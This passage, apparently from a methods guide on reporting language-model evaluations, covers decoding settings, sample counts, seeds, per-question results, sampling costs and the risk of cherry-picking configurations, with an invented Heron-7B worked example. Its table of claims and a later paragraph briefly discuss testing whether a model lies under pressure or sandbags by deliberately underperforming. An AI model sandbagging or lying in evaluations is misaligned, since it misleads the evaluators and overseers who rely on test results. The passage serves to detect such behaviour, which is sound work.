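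STREAM's example text for this criterion gives a token limit and a sample count but no temperature. In the example, the developer draws five answers per question, keeps the best, and draws up to three more if the score is low. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, a question could count as solved 57% of the time with eight attempts (1 − 0.9⁸). The minimum should therefore include the sample count too, so that readers don't mistake the score for single-attempt accuracy.

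Sun's seven-point checklist for research on truthfulness includes the rule that a new method "must beat T/top-p sweeps under matched conditions". It also includes using at least two judge prompts, at least three seeds and confidence intervals from paired comparisons. Three seeds are better than one, but they still give a poor estimate of noise. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the one calculated from three runs.

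Berriche and colleagues, who audited the cybersecurity benchmarks, write that "inference configurations should be pinned in executable code, not only described in text". This would prevent a paper and its script from specifying different temperatures. It would not be enough for a hosted model, because the service can fail to apply a setting in the code.

### What published results leave out

Most published results omit even the basic settings. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared file format for evaluation results and collected existing results in it. The format has standard fields for temperature and sample count, and it marks unknown values as missing instead of filling in a default. On average across the collection's 31 kinds of source, weighted equally, only 23% of results included a temperature, and the same share included a token limit.

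*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap by counting individual results. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 93.9% had no recorded temperature and 95.6% had no recorded token limit. Its data on test runs come from the *Every Eval Ever* collection, so it does not independently confirm the first finding. The figures differ at least partly because large sources carry more weight in a count of individual results.

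Developers' results had the least detail. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outside party had reported, the outside results had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in on average, and the developers' results had none. These figures describe only what a reader can find in the records. Contributors copied many scores from leaderboards and may have left out settings reported elsewhere, such as in a paper's appendix.

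Even a complete record under that study's minimal scheme would not be enough to repeat a run, because for ordinary benchmarks the scheme requires only the temperature and the token limit, not the seed or the sample count.

### A proposed set of fields

None of these documents covers everything that the verdicts discussed so far would need. The following list is a proposal, not an existing standard.

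| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version or weights file, provider, and dates of the run |
| Settings requested | Temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties and stop sequences |
| Settings applied | For each setting: confirmed, accepted but unconfirmed, ignored, rejected or unknown |
| Defaults | The value of every setting left unset, where the tester found it, and when |
| Reasoning | The effort level, and whether the model reasoned before answering |
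| Token limit | The limit, and the share of answers that reached it |
| Samples | The number per question in each condition |
| Aggregation | Average, any right, all right or majority vote, and how refusals and unreadable answers count |
| Seeds | The values used, or a note that the service accepts none |
| Grader | For a model used as judge: its version, prompt and settings |
| Per-question results | Every answer with its score, or scores alone if the questions must stay private |
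| Other configurations | Every other configuration the tester tried, with its score |

Some of these fields look minor but can greatly affect a score. Berriche and colleagues found that one benchmark stopped generation at the first line break, which cut off a Qwen reasoning model before it had given any answer. Removing the stop rule, allowing enough tokens and separating the reasoning from the answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. In another test, a Gemma model gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. Its reported score was 100% because the benchmark left unreadable answers out of the total. Counting them as wrong would have given 0.2%.

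Per-question results let a reader check such choices without running the model again. A reader also needs them to compare two models question by question. Suppose one model gets 83 of 100 questions right and another gets 91. Their 95% intervals, roughly 74% to 89% and 84% to 95%, overlap, so a reader with only the totals might see no clear difference. But if the second model got the same 83 right and eight more, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time.

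### Matching the test to the claim

A test can be unsuitable for its conclusion even when the report lists every setting. For example, an evaluator could fill in every field for a test that uses one greedy answer per question and still be wrong to conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. The next table, also a proposal, lists the minimum evidence for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Mistake it helps to avoid |
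|---|---|---|
| The model does not know a fact | Many samples, with reasoning allowed if the model supports it; with open weights, also a test of whether the right answer ranks above comparable wrong ones | Missing an answer that is not the model's first choice |
| It hallucinates | Counts of right, false and declined answers, and repeated samples where it answered falsely | Taking a rare slip for a stable error |
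| It lies | Repeated belief questions and repeated statements under pressure, at the same settings | Taking an unlucky sample for a lie |
| It sandbags | The distribution of answers to each question, with and without the reason to underperform | Confusing an effect of decoding with deliberate failure |
| It has forgotten something | Leakage at several values of k without truncation, next to a model that never saw the data | Missing an answer that greedy decoding hides |
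| It is more capable than another model | Pass@1 with error bars and, where retries matter, a curve over k | Generalising from one number of attempts |

Stronger claims require more samples. Twenty samples without a right answer can support the claim that the model "rarely gives the answer", but by the 3/n rule, claiming that it does so less than 1% of the time requires about 300 such samples.

Ten answers in each condition can be enough to test for lying if the difference is large. Suppose the model makes a false statement nine times out of ten under pressure and once in ten when asked neutrally. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one of 900 tests. If the counts were six and three, chance would produce such a difference in more than a third of tests, so the tester should draw more answers. This comparison also works when the belief answers are mixed, a case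 that MASK labels "no belief".

Accuracy alone is too coarse a measure for sandbagging. The tester should publish how often the model chose each option in each condition, which would reveal a drift towards certain letters, as seen with Llama. If the service allows it, the tester should also run both conditions at more than one temperature.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) measures capability with passᵏ, the probability that all k attempts succeed, alongside pass@1 and pass@k. A model with a 90% success rate on a task has a pass@10 of almost 100% but a pass¹⁰ of 35%. The pass¹⁰ figure matters most to someone who wants to automate the task and run it ten times without checking the results. Milletarì and Kundu also recommend reporting retries and token use, since a long task may cost too much to repeat.

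### A complete example

The following statement describes an invented test of an invented open model, Heron-7B.

> The testers asked Heron-7B 500 short-answer questions about the history of canals. They used one prompt per question, and the model, which has no reasoning mode, answered directly. They ran the weights released on 3 March 2026 on their own computers from 9 to 11 November 2026, using 16-bit numbers and batches of 32. They overrode the T = 0.7 and top-p = 0.8 in the model's settings file, and the software's log confirms that their own values applied. They set no top-k, penalties or stop sequences, and the log shows all three as off. For each question, they drew one greedy answer and 20 samples at T = 1 and top-p = 1 with seeds 1 to 20. Where none of the 20 was right, they drew 280 more with seeds 21 to 300. The limit was 50 tokens, which 0.3% of answers reached. A program compared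 each answer with a list of accepted wordings and counted refusals and unreadable answers as wrong. The testers tried no other configurations. Greedy decoding gave 210 right answers, and each of those questions also had at least one right sample. The average accuracy of a single sample was 38% (95% interval 34.5% to 41.5%). Of the 290 questions with a wrong greedy answer, 110 had a right answer within 20 samples, 50 more had one within 300, and 130 had none. To estimate how often a right answer would appear by luck, the testers searched the same samples for the answer to a different question of the same type. They found it within 20 samples for 12 of the 290 questions, and within 300 for 38 of the 180 questions with that many samples. For the 130 questions without a right answer, they compared the probability of the right answer with those of four wrong answers of the same type that had also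 never appeared. The right answer ranked first for 31 questions, against 26 expected by chance. A public file contains all 60,900 answers and their scores.

The last comparison uses wrong answers that never appeared in the samples. If the right answer is missing from 300 samples, the model almost certainly gives it a lower probability than the wrong answers that appeared often, so comparing it with those would have a predictable result.

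The two sets of evidence support different conclusions:

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Greedy answers only | "With greedy decoding and one prompt per question, Heron-7B answered 42% of the questions correctly (95% interval 38% to 46%). The test does not show whether it knows the other answers." |
| Full evidence | "A single sample from Heron-7B at T = 1 is right 38% of the time on average. The model can also produce right answers to 110 questions that it fails under greedy decoding, and luck explains few of these. For 50 more, luck could explain most of the right answers. For 130 questions, or 26%, the test found no sign that the model knows the answer when asked in this way." |

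A tester with only the greedy score might have written that the model does not know 58% of the answers. The full evidence supports that claim for 130 questions, fewer than half as many. The model may still know some of those 130 answers, because a different prompt might bring them out and the ranking test could miss a few known facts among many unknown ones.

### What repeated sampling costs

The obvious objection is cost. For a test of 500 questions, the number of output tokens depends mainly on whether the model reasons first:

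| Average length of an answer, including reasoning | One sample per question | 20 samples per question |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1 million | 20 million |
| 20,000 tokens | 10 million | 200 million |

At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, the middle row costs $10 or $200 and the last row costs $100 or $2,000, excluding the prompts and any judge model. Even thorough sampling is cheap when answers are short. If Heron-7B's answers average 20 tokens, all 60,900 come to about 1.2 million tokens, roughly as many as one pass through 500 questions with a 2,000-token chain of thought for each.

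When evaluating long reasoning, a tester may have to choose which practices to follow. The International Network's guide calls it an open question which ones testers with few resources should prioritize. It is reasonable to start with the fields that describe the run, because most of them take almost no effort to record.

Where to add samples should then depend on the claim. If the aim is only to estimate average accuracy, adding questions is more efficient than drawing more samples per question, as the variance formula implies. With success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 and one sample per question, doubling a test of 500 questions reduces the standard error from 2.2 to 1.6 percentage points and takes twice as many samples. Drawing 20 samples for each of the original 500 questions reduces it to 1.4 points but takes 20 times as many.

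To test a claim that a model never does something, the tester can draw a few samples for every question, then many more for a random subset of the questions with no successes. Suppose 180 questions have no successes after 20 samples each. Extending all of them to 300 samples would take another 50,400 answers, or about 101 million tokens at 2,000 tokens per answer. Extending 30 chosen at random would take about 17 million. The tester could then estimate how many of the 180 questions the model can sometimes answer, but could not identify all of them.

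### Closed services and default settings

Testers of closed models can't fill in every field or run every test. They can write "temperature: not supported; documented default 1, checked on 2 December" and draw repeated samples at that default. Without token probabilities, they can't run the ranking test, so they have to make a narrower claim, for example that the model gave no right answer in 300 samples at the provider's settings.

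Providers could remove much of the uncertainty by returning each answer with the settings used to generate it. Where they consider a detail sensitive, they could follow ISED's distinction between public readers and trusted bodies, and share more with a government institute than with the public. Decoding settings would seldom need such protection, but per-question results might, because published questions can end up in training data and some describe dangerous procedures.

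For claims about ordinary use, it is reasonable to test only the default settings, because those are what customers get. The report still has to give their values, because providers change them. The default is also usually random sampling, so a single answer doesn't show what customers get.

The argument is weaker for claims about risk. Someone trying to extract private data can prompt a model 1,000 times at its default settings, and anyone who downloads an open model can choose the temperature. The International Network's guide similarly suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

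### When authors can pick the best setting

Asking for results under more configurations could make reporting worse if authors publish only the most flattering ones. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method. Four models each came first under at least one combination. The study used greedy decoding throughout, so the differences did not come from temperature. Choosing decoding settings as well would give authors even more freedom to select a flattering result.

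The count of four somewhat exaggerates the problem. Between them, two of those models came first under 24 of the 26 combinations, usually by a wide margin. The other two each came first once, one by a single question and the other by three. Publishing all the results makes such narrow wins easy to recognise. Parupudi released the score for every question under every combination, so anyone can recalculate the results in seconds.

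Reporting the best score from several temperatures can inflate the result by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly at all ten temperatures a tester tries. The best of the ten scores will average about 58%, although no temperature is better than another. The same bias can work against a new method. If a researcher follows Sun's rule and compares it with the best of many temperatures on the same questions, chance inflates the score of the simpler alternative.

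Using separate questions for tuning and reporting avoids this bias. The International Network's guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning as a starting point, which leaves 100 to 150 questions of a 500-question test for the published score. With 125 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points, twice as large as with all 500.

A tester who doesn't need to tune anything can avoid this loss by naming the main configuration before the run and using every question. The tester can then report results at other settings beside the main score to show how much the conclusion depends on decoding.
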